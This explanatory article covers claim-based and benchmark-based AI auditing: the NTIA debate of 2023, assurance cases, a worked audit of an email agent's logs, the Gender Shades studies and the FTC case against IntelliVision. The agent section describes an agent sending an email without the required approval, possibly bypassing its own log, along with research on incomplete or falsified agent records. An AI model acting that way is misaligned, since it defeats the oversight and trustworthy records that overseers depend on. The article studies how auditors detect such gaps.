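# Claim-based and benchmark-based auditing of AI and machine learning systems

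## What an audit checks, and the dispute over claims and benchmarks

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an independent examination of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The auditee is the company or body under examination. Auditors use two main approaches. In a claim-based audit, they gather evidence to determine whether a statement about the system is true, for instance that it deletes customers' files within a day. In a benchmark-based audit, they measure the system against an accepted test and report the result. Specialists disagree about which of the two an audit should be, most plainly in a public exchange in 2023.

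### The exchange of 2023

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US President on telecommunications and information policy, published a request for comments on AI accountability in the Federal Register (2023). NTIA noted that official and academic documents used "assessment" and "audit" in various ways. An assessment was often a company's review of its own system, while an audit often meant "an external review of an AI system at a point in time", done "to assess performance against accepted benchmarks".

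*Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, written by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf for the security firm, called this definition too narrow. She argued that an audit should assess verifiable regulatory, safety, ethical or technical claims, and that somebody must be answerable for each one. In her view, benchmarks serve only as evidence for or against a claim. She also criticized NTIA for leaving independence out of the definition, citing IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical systems, which describes a functional safety audit as a "systematic and independent examination".

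NTIA can be partly defended because it was describing how people used the word, without proposing that they keep using it that way. Elsewhere in the Federal Register notice, it asked whether audits should be structured differently for verifying a claim, verifying legal compliance and assuring compliance with non-binding goals. It also relayed a warning that narrow audits can create a false sense of assurance. So the agency was already considering claim-based audits, and Khlaaf's objection applies mainly to turning a common usage into the definition.

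In its March 2024 report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), NTIA kept both kinds of audit. The chapter on the *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) lists claim validation as one purpose, with the question "Is the AI system performing as claimed with the stated limitations?" NTIA saw an advantage in the fact that this question suits a yes-or-no answer, and another in the remedies that US consumer protection law already provides against companies that make false claims. It also described evaluations that use criteria independent of the company's claims, such as how accurately the system does its task or whether its outputs discriminate unlawfully. A footnote there cites the Trail of Bits comment and summarises it as a preference for "verifiable claims as opposed to accepted benchmarks". This summary opposes the two more sharply than Khlaaf did, because it omits her point that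 benchmarks can serve as evidence.

NTIA also listed what an audit should contain in the chapter *Independent Evaluations* (2024). The first item is whether the system is fit for its purpose and performs as claimed, and this is the only item required for an audit that only validates claims. The second is whether the system has reduced risks sufficiently, according to independent evaluators "and/or appropriate benchmarks". NTIA agreed with Khlaaf on independence and cited her. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), it held that companies should have to prove that their systems perform as claimed and in a trustworthy manner. But it did not say whether claims or benchmarks come first, and its "and/or" leaves that to each auditor.

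### What makes a claim checkable

A claim is a statement about a system or its maker that evidence can support or refute. Khlaaf lists four kinds: regulatory, safety, ethical and technical. An example of a regulatory claim is "This system automatically records events over its lifetime, as Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires." A carmaker makes a safety claim if it states that its automated car has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on highways in clear weather. A developer makes an ethical claim if it promises never to sell systems designed to cause harm. That promise is hard to check because it concerns intentions and the future. A technical claim might be that a piece of software gets at most 5% of the words wrong when it transcribes emergency phone calls in a certain city.

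Much of what companies say about their systems is too loose to check at all. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives "our agent is safe" as an example that fails before anyone has opened a record. (An agent here is an AI program that takes actions, such as sending emails.) For a claim about an agent to be auditable, Zhao requires four things in advance:

- the policy that the agent is supposed to follow, and its version
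- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes them
- the decision rule

Zhao adapted these from accountancy. Before accountants accept an assurance engagement, in which they check someone's statement against criteria, they ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence.

Before reading the evidence, the auditor sets a decision rule that specifies which results support the claim and which contradict it. Otherwise, the auditor could see a score and then choose a pass mark to suit it. In *Assessing AI*, a survey of audit methods for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) likewise recommends defining the acceptable range first for every kind of test.

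To test the transcription claim, an auditor could reasonably measure the error rate on a sample of calls and compute a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the sample. The result supports the claim if the whole range is below 5% and contradicts it if the whole range is above 5%. If the range includes 5%, as with a measured rate of 4.8% and a range from 4.3% to 5.3%, the auditor should report the claim as undecided. Zhao also has a third verdict, "undecidable", mainly for cases where a necessary record is missing. Such a verdict is useful because claims may not always yield the plain yes or no that NTIA hopes for.

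The transcription claim also names its operating conditions, which are the uses, users and settings it covers (here, emergency calls made by telephone in one city). Engineers often call these the "operational design domain". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or data with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare systems. Transcription software could get a valid score on a benchmark of a thousand recorded calls even if the testers never considered its intended use.

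### Claims, arguments and evidence

Khlaaf's position has a history in safety engineering, and it reached the AI debate largely through *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which Khlaaf co-authored. The paper grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. It responded to frustration that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether any of them kept to those principles. The paper began with the broad subject of trust in AI development and was narrowed during writing to verifiable claims, defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". NTIA's request had cited the paper for its proposal that developers pay bounties to people who find flaws in AI systems. Khlaaf pointed the agency instead to verifiable claims, the idea in the paper's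 subtitle.

For the structure of such claims Brundage and colleagues drew on the assurance case, a documented body of evidence and argument for a top-level claim such as the safety of a nuclear power plant. Where the claim is that a system is safe enough for a stated use, engineers speak of a safety case. Some regulators grant a licence or certificate only when the argument satisfies them. A common way to lay out the reasoning is the Claims, Arguments, and Evidence framework, which engineers use in aviation, nuclear power and defence. An invented example for the transcription software would look like this:

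- Claim: in this city's emergency calls, the software gets at most 5% of words wrong.
- Evidence: on a benchmark of 1,000 recorded phone calls, it got 3% of words wrong.
- Argument: the recordings resemble the city's calls in line quality, accents and background noise, so the error rate should carry over.
- Assumption: the city will run the same version of the software that the auditor tested.

The third line matters most for the dispute. It is the warrant, the reasoning that justifies the step from evidence to claim. Suppose the recordings had been of volunteers reading the news aloud in a quiet studio. The software might still have scored 3%, and that score would accurately measure its performance on those recordings. But the third line would be false, so the result would no longer support the claim. It would not refute the claim either, since the software might still do well on real calls.

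The argument can itself need support. "The recordings resemble the city's calls" is what the framework calls a subclaim, and an auditor could test it by comparing the benchmark with a sample of the city's own recordings. An assumption is a claim made without justification, and writing it down at least lets readers see where the case lacks support. Brundage and colleagues list testing, the design, the development process, earlier experience and formal (mathematical) analysis as sources of evidence, so a benchmark result is only one kind of evidence among several.

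They acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified, and that a company can make true, verifiable statements without being responsible in a wider sense.

### Why Khlaaf would not start from a benchmark

Khlaaf gave two reasons in her comments. The first is that an accepted benchmark may be too narrow for the claim or irrelevant to it. The second is that most assessments of AI systems examine general properties without considering what anyone claims about the system, so nobody has said where and for whom it is supposed to work.

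To take an example of the first reason, an average error rate of 3% of words could conceal a much higher rate for street names, which an ambulance crew needs. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) argue in *Dead Zone of Accountability* that mainstream machine-learning research tends to overlook such gaps and treats benchmark performance as sufficient evidence even for claims of social benefit, for which it is "far from enough". Bogen adds problems with the tests themselves. Test questions may have leaked into the model's training data, small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the answers, and a developer who optimises for one metric can make it meaningless. Not all of these problems count against benchmarks as such, since a careful auditor can look for leaked questions. But somebody has to check the score's validity, the degree to which evidence and reasoning justify a given interpretation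 of it, and a basic benchmark-based audit need not include that check.

Khlaaf (2023) explained her second reason more fully in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published three months before the comments were due. The paper borrows the operational design domain from automated driving, where it describes the conditions in which a car is designed to operate properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, come with no such description. People use them for legal research, medical questions and homework, and each use can cause different harms. Khlaaf concluded that evaluating such a model's risks is "intractable" without stated operating conditions. She proposed a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She compared this with aviation, where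 regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle for all purposes.

That paper adds a step that her comments to NTIA leave mostly implicit. Safety engineers ask what harm a system may do, including harm it does while working exactly as its designers intended. On that view, a high score on a benchmark of task performance shows that the system does its task well but not that it is safe, and only an analysis of the particular use can uncover the hazards.

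A model with fifty uses needs fifty assessments, and someone must decide how much risk is tolerable in each. Khlaaf wanted legislatures, rulemaking bodies and regulators to help set those thresholds, because where the law sets none, the developers' own apply by default. She accepted that full safety-case procedures would be too rigorous for AI applications that are not mission-critical.

She made another concession that is slightly at odds with her opening statement. Risk assessors normally know roughly what a system can do and how it fails, but they do not yet fully know this about large language models. She therefore recommended running application-specific benchmarks before the risk assessment. The benchmark then comes before any claim. Benchmarks seem to be useful for discovery as well as proof, and her rule about evidence seems to apply to their use as proof.

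### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks let people compare systems. If four vendors offer a city transcription software, and each has had a claim in its own words audited, the city may learn that all four claims are true and still not know which product to buy. It could compare the products more easily if all four had scores from the same test. Bogen finds that assessments with a defined metric are easier for the people concerned to understand and easier to compare with baselines, required thresholds and other systems' results, and that they can be particularly effective in getting a company to act. An evaluator can also repeat the test after an update to see whether the results have changed. In *Standardize Evaluations As Appropriate* (2024), NTIA called standards important for evaluations that others can replicate and compare.

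Once a benchmark exists, testing another system on it takes little extra work, whereas a claim-based audit may need new evidence and a new argument for each claim. This advantage depends on having a suitable benchmark, and Bogen points out that many proposals for AI accountability rely on ready-made tests and data that may not exist. She also describes an independent monitor's review of whether the lending company Upstart treated borrowers fairly. The two sides had no agreed measure and reached an impasse over how to determine whether another model would produce smaller disparities between groups at equal accuracy. In particular, they disagreed about how to handle statistical uncertainty. An accepted benchmark would have prevented at least some of that disagreement, but if the benchmark itself had been disputed, they would have argued about that instead.

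A company that writes its own claims can write ones that are easy to meet. The maker of the transcription software might say nothing about callers with strong accents, pass its audit with an honest result, and leave the public with a better impression of the software than it deserves. With a common benchmark, the company being audited does not choose what is tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) shares this concern about audits of companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. It argues that auditors should be free to define their own metrics and criteria, because an auditor who can only validate the approach a company has already picked is too constrained.

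This seems the strongest of the three points, but it is less an argument for benchmarks than for having someone other than the auditee choose what the audit checks. That protects the public whether the audit uses claims or benchmarks. Regulators can write claims too, and regulatory claims come first on Khlaaf's list. A company can also choose a flattering benchmark if nobody stops it.

### Most audits are mixtures

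Most real audits mix the two approaches. NTIA's notice in the Federal Register cited an early example, in which Christo Wilson and colleagues audited a hiring tool whose maker claimed that it satisfied the four-fifths rule. Under this test from US employment discrimination law, a tool's selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of its rate for the most-selected group. The audit could fit either category because it tested the company's own claim using a metric and pass mark set outside the company.

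A legal settlement can produce the same mixture. After the US Department of Justice accused Meta of discrimination in housing advertisements, the two sides negotiated metrics for the system that decides who sees which advertisement. As Bogen recounts, the Department then required Meta to engage a third-party reviewer to verify that the system complied with them. The reviewer both measured performance against agreed numbers and checked whether Meta had kept its commitments.

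Brundage and colleagues, who did most to bring claims into the AI debate, have always allowed for auditing against standards as well. In 2020 they wrote that a third-party audit might check a developer's claims or instead compare its efforts with independent standards. By 2026 they had combined the two, defining frontier AI auditing as verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. For each type of risk, they want the auditor to check the company's claims and to compare its systems and practices with its own stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

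## An email agent and the claim that a person approves every message

Logs can settle some claims that test scores cannot, and Zhao works through an example. A firm has an agent that reads a folder of documents, summarises it and emails documents to people. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". On 6 March 2026, the agent emails an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in its chat window. The firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, recorded the delivery, but its authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no record of a permission for it. Zhao invented the firm, the emails and the logs for teaching and ran no agent, so the case shows the reasoning but not how often real agents send mail without approval.

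A benchmark could measure how readily an agent asks before it acts. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this in ten models. The models first judged proposed actions, choosing whether to go ahead, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. When they had to do such tasks themselves with simulated tools, all ten stopped to ask less often, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A firm that quoted only the judging score could badly mislead its customers. Even the score for acting would not show what happened to the firm's emails in March, because the agent might ask every time in the tests and then run at the firm with its approval step switched off. Before the agent enters service, though, there are no emails to examine, so a firm choosing between agents would have to rely largely on tests like Pochampally's.

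### Rewriting the statement

The firm's statement has none of the four things that Zhao requires of an auditable claim. The rewritten version has all of them:

| What the claim must name | Entry for the email agent |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every email with an attachment to an outside address needs a grant (a permission from the authorisation server) that names the recipient and the exact file, and that a signed-in person approved before sending |
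| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to outside addresses, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Obtainable records and their writers | The agent's log, written by the agent; the grant log, written by the authorisation server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if the records establish that any such email violated P-7; supported if they cover every such email and each one complied; otherwise undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record |

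The claim is now that all the agent's outside emails with attachments in March complied with version 3 of P-7. Zhao acknowledges that this is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, so the audit would not count one in which the agent pasted a confidential paragraph into the body. It also accepts one approval for a batch of documents going to the same recipient, and covers only one version of the policy.

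The new claim is stricter in one respect, because a click in the agent's chat window no longer counts as approval, and the verdict depends on this change.

### What the records show

Suppose the auditor starts with only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step, and it lets the agent email any address, although the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. The unrestricted email access is worth reporting, but the auditor can't tell whether the claim about March is true, because the configuration contains no emails.

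When the logs arrive, all three are consistent for an email labelled tx-19. The authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that a signed-in user had approved a grant for this recipient and this file. Four seconds later, the gateway recorded the delivery and a hash of the attachment, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The hash matches the one in the grant, and the agent's own log names the same grant, so this email complied with P-7. The March claim still lacks support because the auditor has not yet matched all the other deliveries to grants.

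The email to the press address, tx-23, has a confirmation from the chat window but no grant. The authorisation server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none. This contradicts the March claim. Zhao cites a draft internet standard on agent identity, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent's log shows only that its interface registered a confirmation under a user's account.

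This verdict applies to the rewritten claim. The user may well have approved tx-23 in the everyday sense of the firm's statement by clicking in the chat window, and an auditor who reported that nobody approved it would be going beyond the evidence. Zhao similarly argues that the verdict does not show that the user lacked the intent to send.

For another email, tx-31, the agent's log does not identify a grant and lacks the identifier that links entries across the three systems. The authorisation server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so Zhao calls this email undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proved a related result in *Auditable Agents*, whose framework Zhao extends from single actions to claims about many actions. If a log omits a field that a policy depends on, nobody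 can decide from that log whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains.

A company has an incentive to lose a log that contradicts its claim, because the verdict is then "undecidable" instead of "contradicted". Whoever commissions the audit can remove this incentive by placing the burden of proof on the company, as NTIA proposed. An undecidable claim would then count as one the company had failed to prove.

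Finally, the auditor checks the agent's log for tampering and finds none. The gateway recorded four outside emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that skips its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email, and it stays undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

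### Why one email refutes the claim and a thousand may not support it

The claim covers every email in its scope, so a single email sent without a person's approval makes it false. To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out violations that nobody recorded.

Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sent only emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sent *c* without a grant and left *c* out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both histories, but the claim is true in the first and false in the second. For an auditor who reads only that log, the only safe answer is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. If an independent gateway also keeps a log, *c* appears there and the auditor can tell the histories apart.

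Refuting the claim also requires part of the log to be complete. tx-23 violates the claim because it had no grant, and the auditor can infer that only if the grant log is complete for the relevant period. If the storage migration had also destroyed that part of the log, tx-23 would have been undecidable too.

The proofs assume that the agent and the team running it may omit actions but never invent them, and that the independent systems accurately record whatever passes through them. The second assumption is a large one in Zhao's case, because the same firm runs all three systems, and its identity team and IT department export the logs. This arrangement protects the auditor against a faulty agent or a dishonest team, but much less against a firm that wants to deceive its auditor.

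### Three conditions that agents add

Accountants already look for missing entries and have different people approve and make payments. Zhao argues that agents make these checks harder because an agent often writes the only record of what it did, including its own approvals. The EU AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Zhao therefore sets three conditions.

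Someone other than the auditee must record the agent's actions. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks, the software that runs agents and writes their logs, and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting that software. Records can also omit actions without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. When a model requested several actions in one reply, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

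**Authorisation tied to the exact action.** An approval to email "the report" is weak evidence if the agent can change the recipient or the file afterwards. P-7 prevents this by requiring the grant to name both, but it cannot ensure that the person knows what is in the file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a grant could name both correctly and satisfy a policy like P-7 even though the email breaks the user's instruction. In the paper's study of 80 volunteers, people approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional approval prompt and 43% when the exact details of the action were on screen. The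 best of the four designs, which restated the user's restriction and traced where the file came from, reduced this to 24%.

**Completeness versus integrity.** A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if nothing is missing. Engineers often protect integrity with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so later edits can be detected. But a hash chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. Dai and colleagues made one agent's software write false records in 28 runs, omitting a model reply in half and inserting an invented sentence in the other half. The software's own hash chain detected none of the changes, while a ledger kept outside the software exposed them in all 28 runs.

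In a harder test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, comparison with the outside ledger detected 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Dai and colleagues also found a partial solution for cases where a firm controls every log. The company supplying the model keeps its own copies of the calls, and all 708 matched the ledger exactly. Recipients' mail servers might provide the same kind of check for emails, if their owners cooperated.

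These results support the idea of a second record but do not test Zhao's verdicts. Zhao did not test them either, but suggests doing so by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### When the claim rests on an evaluation

Another of Zhao's examples is the claim "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege", meaning that it spots agents with more permissions than their tasks need. The evidence is a benchmark result. Zhao asks the company to name exactly what it evaluated and which version of the test it used, to compare the result with a trivial baseline on each source of data, and to let others rerun the test with the same software.

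Zhao demonstrates this on CatchBench, a benchmark from the same research group, with 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A set of rules based on published security guidance averaged 0.654 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Flagging every configuration as over-privileged scored 0.601, so the rules were only slightly better than no judgement at all. The rules' scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across sources. They beat flagging everything on four sources and fell just below it on the other two. On one of those four, a method that looked only at the order of the declarations scored 1.000, so the score there reflected how the dataset was built.

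The result supports the claim that the rules beat a trivial baseline on four of the six sources, but not that they will find excess permissions in a new company's agents. Using the benchmark as evidence and limiting the claim to what that evidence supports is close to what Khlaaf recommended. But Zhao doesn't say how far a method must beat the baseline to pass, so the decision rule is looser than the one for the emails.

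### What the method takes from accountancy

The accountancy rules that Zhao adapted come from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements other than audits and reviews of past financial statements. The standard requires an appropriate subject matter as well as suitable criteria and obtainable evidence (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, 2022). In the email case, P-7 supplies the criteria, the March emails are the subject matter and the three logs are the evidence.

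The standard defines criteria as "the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate the underlying subject matter". A benchmark in this sense can be any basis for comparison, including a written policy, and not only a fixed set of test tasks. So in the accountants' usage, even an audit of the email claim measures something against a benchmark. The two meanings of "benchmark" may account for some of the disagreement of 2023.

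Zhao leaves out materiality, sampling and auditor independence, although the standard requires auditors to be independent before they accept the work. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people relying on the report. An accountant who found one harmless unapproved email among 10,000 might judge it immaterial, while the verdict under Zhao's rule would be "contradicted". The strict rule seems right for a promise about every email, and a single email to a journalist can do a lot of damage. But customers can't tell from the verdict alone whether the firm failed to approve one email or half of them, so the auditor should also report the number of unapproved emails.

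Accountants also test selectively, which is one reason the standard describes even its higher level of assurance as less than absolute. Suppose the auditor checked a random 300 of the 10,000 emails and found no violation. With 95% confidence, that would rule out a violation rate much above 1%, but 1% is still 100 emails. The sample could support a claim that at least 98% of the emails complied, but not that all of them did. This omission matters little in the email case because software can compare whole logs, but it would matter more if a person had to read each message.

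### Whether the narrow claim is still the one that matters

Customers who read that a person approves every external email probably want assurance that someone would stop the agent from sending the wrong thing. The audited claim is narrower than that, and a firm could pass the audit and then advertise the result as though it covered the original statement.

ISAE 3000 has safeguards against this that Zhao did not carry over. Suitable criteria must not omit factors that could reasonably affect the decisions of the report's users, and criteria written specially for an engagement are unsuitable if they would mislead those users. Where an audit covers only part of a subject, the accountant may need to ask whether the company is keeping quiet about more significant parts with worse results. In the email case, that means asking why P-7 covers only attachments. If the agent sends most of its confidential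 material in the body of its emails, the auditor should reject the criteria as incomplete. Zhao's worksheet prints the original statement next to the rewritten claim and lists what still cannot be checked, so a careful reader can see the gap. But it does not require the auditor to reject a claim for being too narrow. Adding the accountants' test would address much of the objection, whereas keeping the vague statement would not, because nobody could check it.

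The harder part of the objection concerns approvals given without thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and testers who know they are not working on their own projects may be less careful. Even so, people seem to approve many requests without considering them. The report also lends some support to Zhao's acceptance of batch approvals, since users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual requests, though they may have rejected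 many of the plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Asking approvers to write down their reasons would help only partly. Zhao leaves open what an individual decision record should contain. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) asks for enough detail that a later reader could explain the decision and challenge it. Software can check that the required fields are present but not whether the reasons are true, and people often give none. Brandes examined 25 real statements by online platforms about content they had restricted and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule.

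An auditor could instead measure attention as Anthropic did, by planting emails that the approver should refuse and counting the refusals. The firm would then need a second claim, about the share of bad emails its approvers catch, supported by a test score.

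## Face analysis: a public benchmark, and a company's accuracy claims

The email audit started from a promise the firm had made to its customers. In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were selling software that labels the face in a photograph as male or female, but had promised almost nothing about its accuracy. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), one of the strongest cases for auditing by benchmark, used its own benchmark to show that all three products did far worse on darker-skinned women than on anyone else.

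### Building the test set

Buolamwini and Gebru first checked who appeared in two existing sets of face photographs. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, which the US standards institute NIST released, and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A. A product can fail badly on such a small group and still have a good average. At the error rates Buolamwini and Gebru later measured for each group, IBM's software would get about 5% of faces wrong on IJB-A's mix of people, but it got 12.1% wrong on their more balanced set.

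The new set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, consists of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had high shares of women, and the six countries gave a wide range of skin types. Three people, including both authors, labelled each portrait by gender and by skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk. A surgical dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The gender labels were based on names, titles and appearance, so they record perceived gender. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set.

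In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the three products on the portraits. The table shows the share of faces each product mislabelled.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The set has about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance could shift their error rates by five or six percentage points in either direction, far too little to explain the gaps.

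Poor photographs were a more serious alternative explanation, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were about as sharp as the European ones, had consistent lighting and included people of both skin groups. Among these portraits, Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else, so photo quality was at most part of the explanation. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that skin colour itself may not be the whole cause either, since it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the companies' training data.

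### Why the audit needed no claim

None of the three companies had published results on a gender benchmark. Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its terms of use, and Microsoft warned that its service "may not always be 100% precise". An auditor who began with these statements would have had nothing to refute. Microsoft's warning, for example, is true even of software that mislabels a fifth of darker-skinned women.

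Buolamwini and Gebru needed only the same access as any customer, a set of labeled portraits, and a scoring rule. The companies could not avoid the audit by keeping quiet, and buyers could compare the three products because all of them were given the same test.

Khlaaf might reply that the study did test a claim, which the researchers supplied themselves, that the products work equally well for everyone. That description is fair and consistent with her position. But an auditor who waits for a company to make a claim would have missed the problem.

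The benchmark has no pass mark, so the case that the companies should close the gaps depends on an argument about fairness as well as the scores. The scores also cover only posed portraits and one task. Buolamwini and Gebru argued that errors would probably be more common in everyday photographs, because their portraits showed cooperative people facing the camera. This is a plausible reason to extend their findings, but they did not test it. The study also did not measure how well software identifies individuals, which is mostly what police forces want it for.

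### What the named companies did next

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, without naming them in the paper, and published the names in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Product | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
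| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates fell too. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, but on darker-skinned women they did about as badly as the named companies had a year earlier.

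IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which supports the idea that naming companies makes them improve. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved without being named, from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini therefore drew no conclusion about how fast those two companies had progressed.

### Did the products improve only on the test?

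A company that knows the test can tune its software to those photographs without making it better for other people. Raji and Buolamwini had not published the benchmark or given it to any company before the second test. This gave only partial protection, because the portraits were on parliamentary websites and the 2018 paper contained enough detail for anyone to rebuild the set, and IBM built its own version.

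Raji and Buolamwini accepted that the new products might be overfitted to the benchmark, and they suggested testing them on a separate dataset with a similar mix of people. Without such a test, the follow-up supports the claim that the products got better at labelling these portraits, but it doesn't show how much they improved on other faces. IBM and Microsoft suggested that more varied training data had helped. If it did, some of the improvement probably extends to other faces.

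The measured error rate also depends heavily on which answers are counted. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and measured 16.97%. Each figure could be correct under its own rule, but a customer who uses every answer should expect an error rate closer to 16.97%.

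NIST's face recognition tests are harder to prepare for because developers submit their software and NIST runs it on photographs from government databases. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), NIST's study of differences between demographic groups, used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, supplied by the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. It found that many algorithms wrongly matched photographs of two different people far more often when the people were African American or Asian than when they were white. Matching faces is a different task from labelling gender, so a company can't cite progress on one as evidence about the other. For the same reason, the NIST results don't show that the 2018 improvements were illusory.

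### IntelliVision's claims and the evidence

In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced an action against IntelliVision that used NIST's results as evidence. IntelliVision sold face recognition software for products such as home security systems and, unlike the companies in *Gender Shades*, had made bold claims. The table compares those claims with the evidence in the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*.

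| IntelliVision's claim | Evidence the FTC cited | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Its accuracy is among the highest on the market | NIST's results put it outside the top 100 on one main measure; the company had no tests to support the claim | False or misleading |
| It trained the software on millions of faces | It used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them | False or misleading |
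| The software has zero gender or racial bias | NIST's results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth; the company had no tests to support the claim | False, misleading or unsubstantiated |
| No photo or video can fool the software | The company's tests were too weak for such an absolute claim and did not compare demographic groups | False, misleading or unsubstantiated |

IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them. The FTC made the order final in January 2025.

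NIST's accepted benchmark was well suited to the accuracy claim because the claim compares IntelliVision with its competitors, and NIST gives all developers' algorithms the same test. IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The FTC cited the false non-match rate, which is the share of cases in which the software fails to recognise that two photographs show the same person. In December 2023, at least 100 algorithms had a lower rate than IntelliVision's.

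The FTC needed a warrant and a decision rule to get from that ranking to a verdict. The warrant is that the algorithms in NIST's list fairly represent the market, which is roughly right, although some of them may never have been on sale. Nobody had set a decision rule in advance for how high a product must rank to have "one of the highest" accuracy rates, but this hardly matters here because no sensible cut-off would include a product outside the top 100. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* adds that the company ranked 74th and 95th in two categories of another NIST test, in which software searches a database for a matching face. Those ranks are better but still don't support the claim.

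To check the claim about training data, the FTC had to establish what data the company had, because a test score can't be used to work out how many people's faces a developer used. The claim about the emails likewise could be checked only with records.

### Why the same tests could not settle "zero bias"

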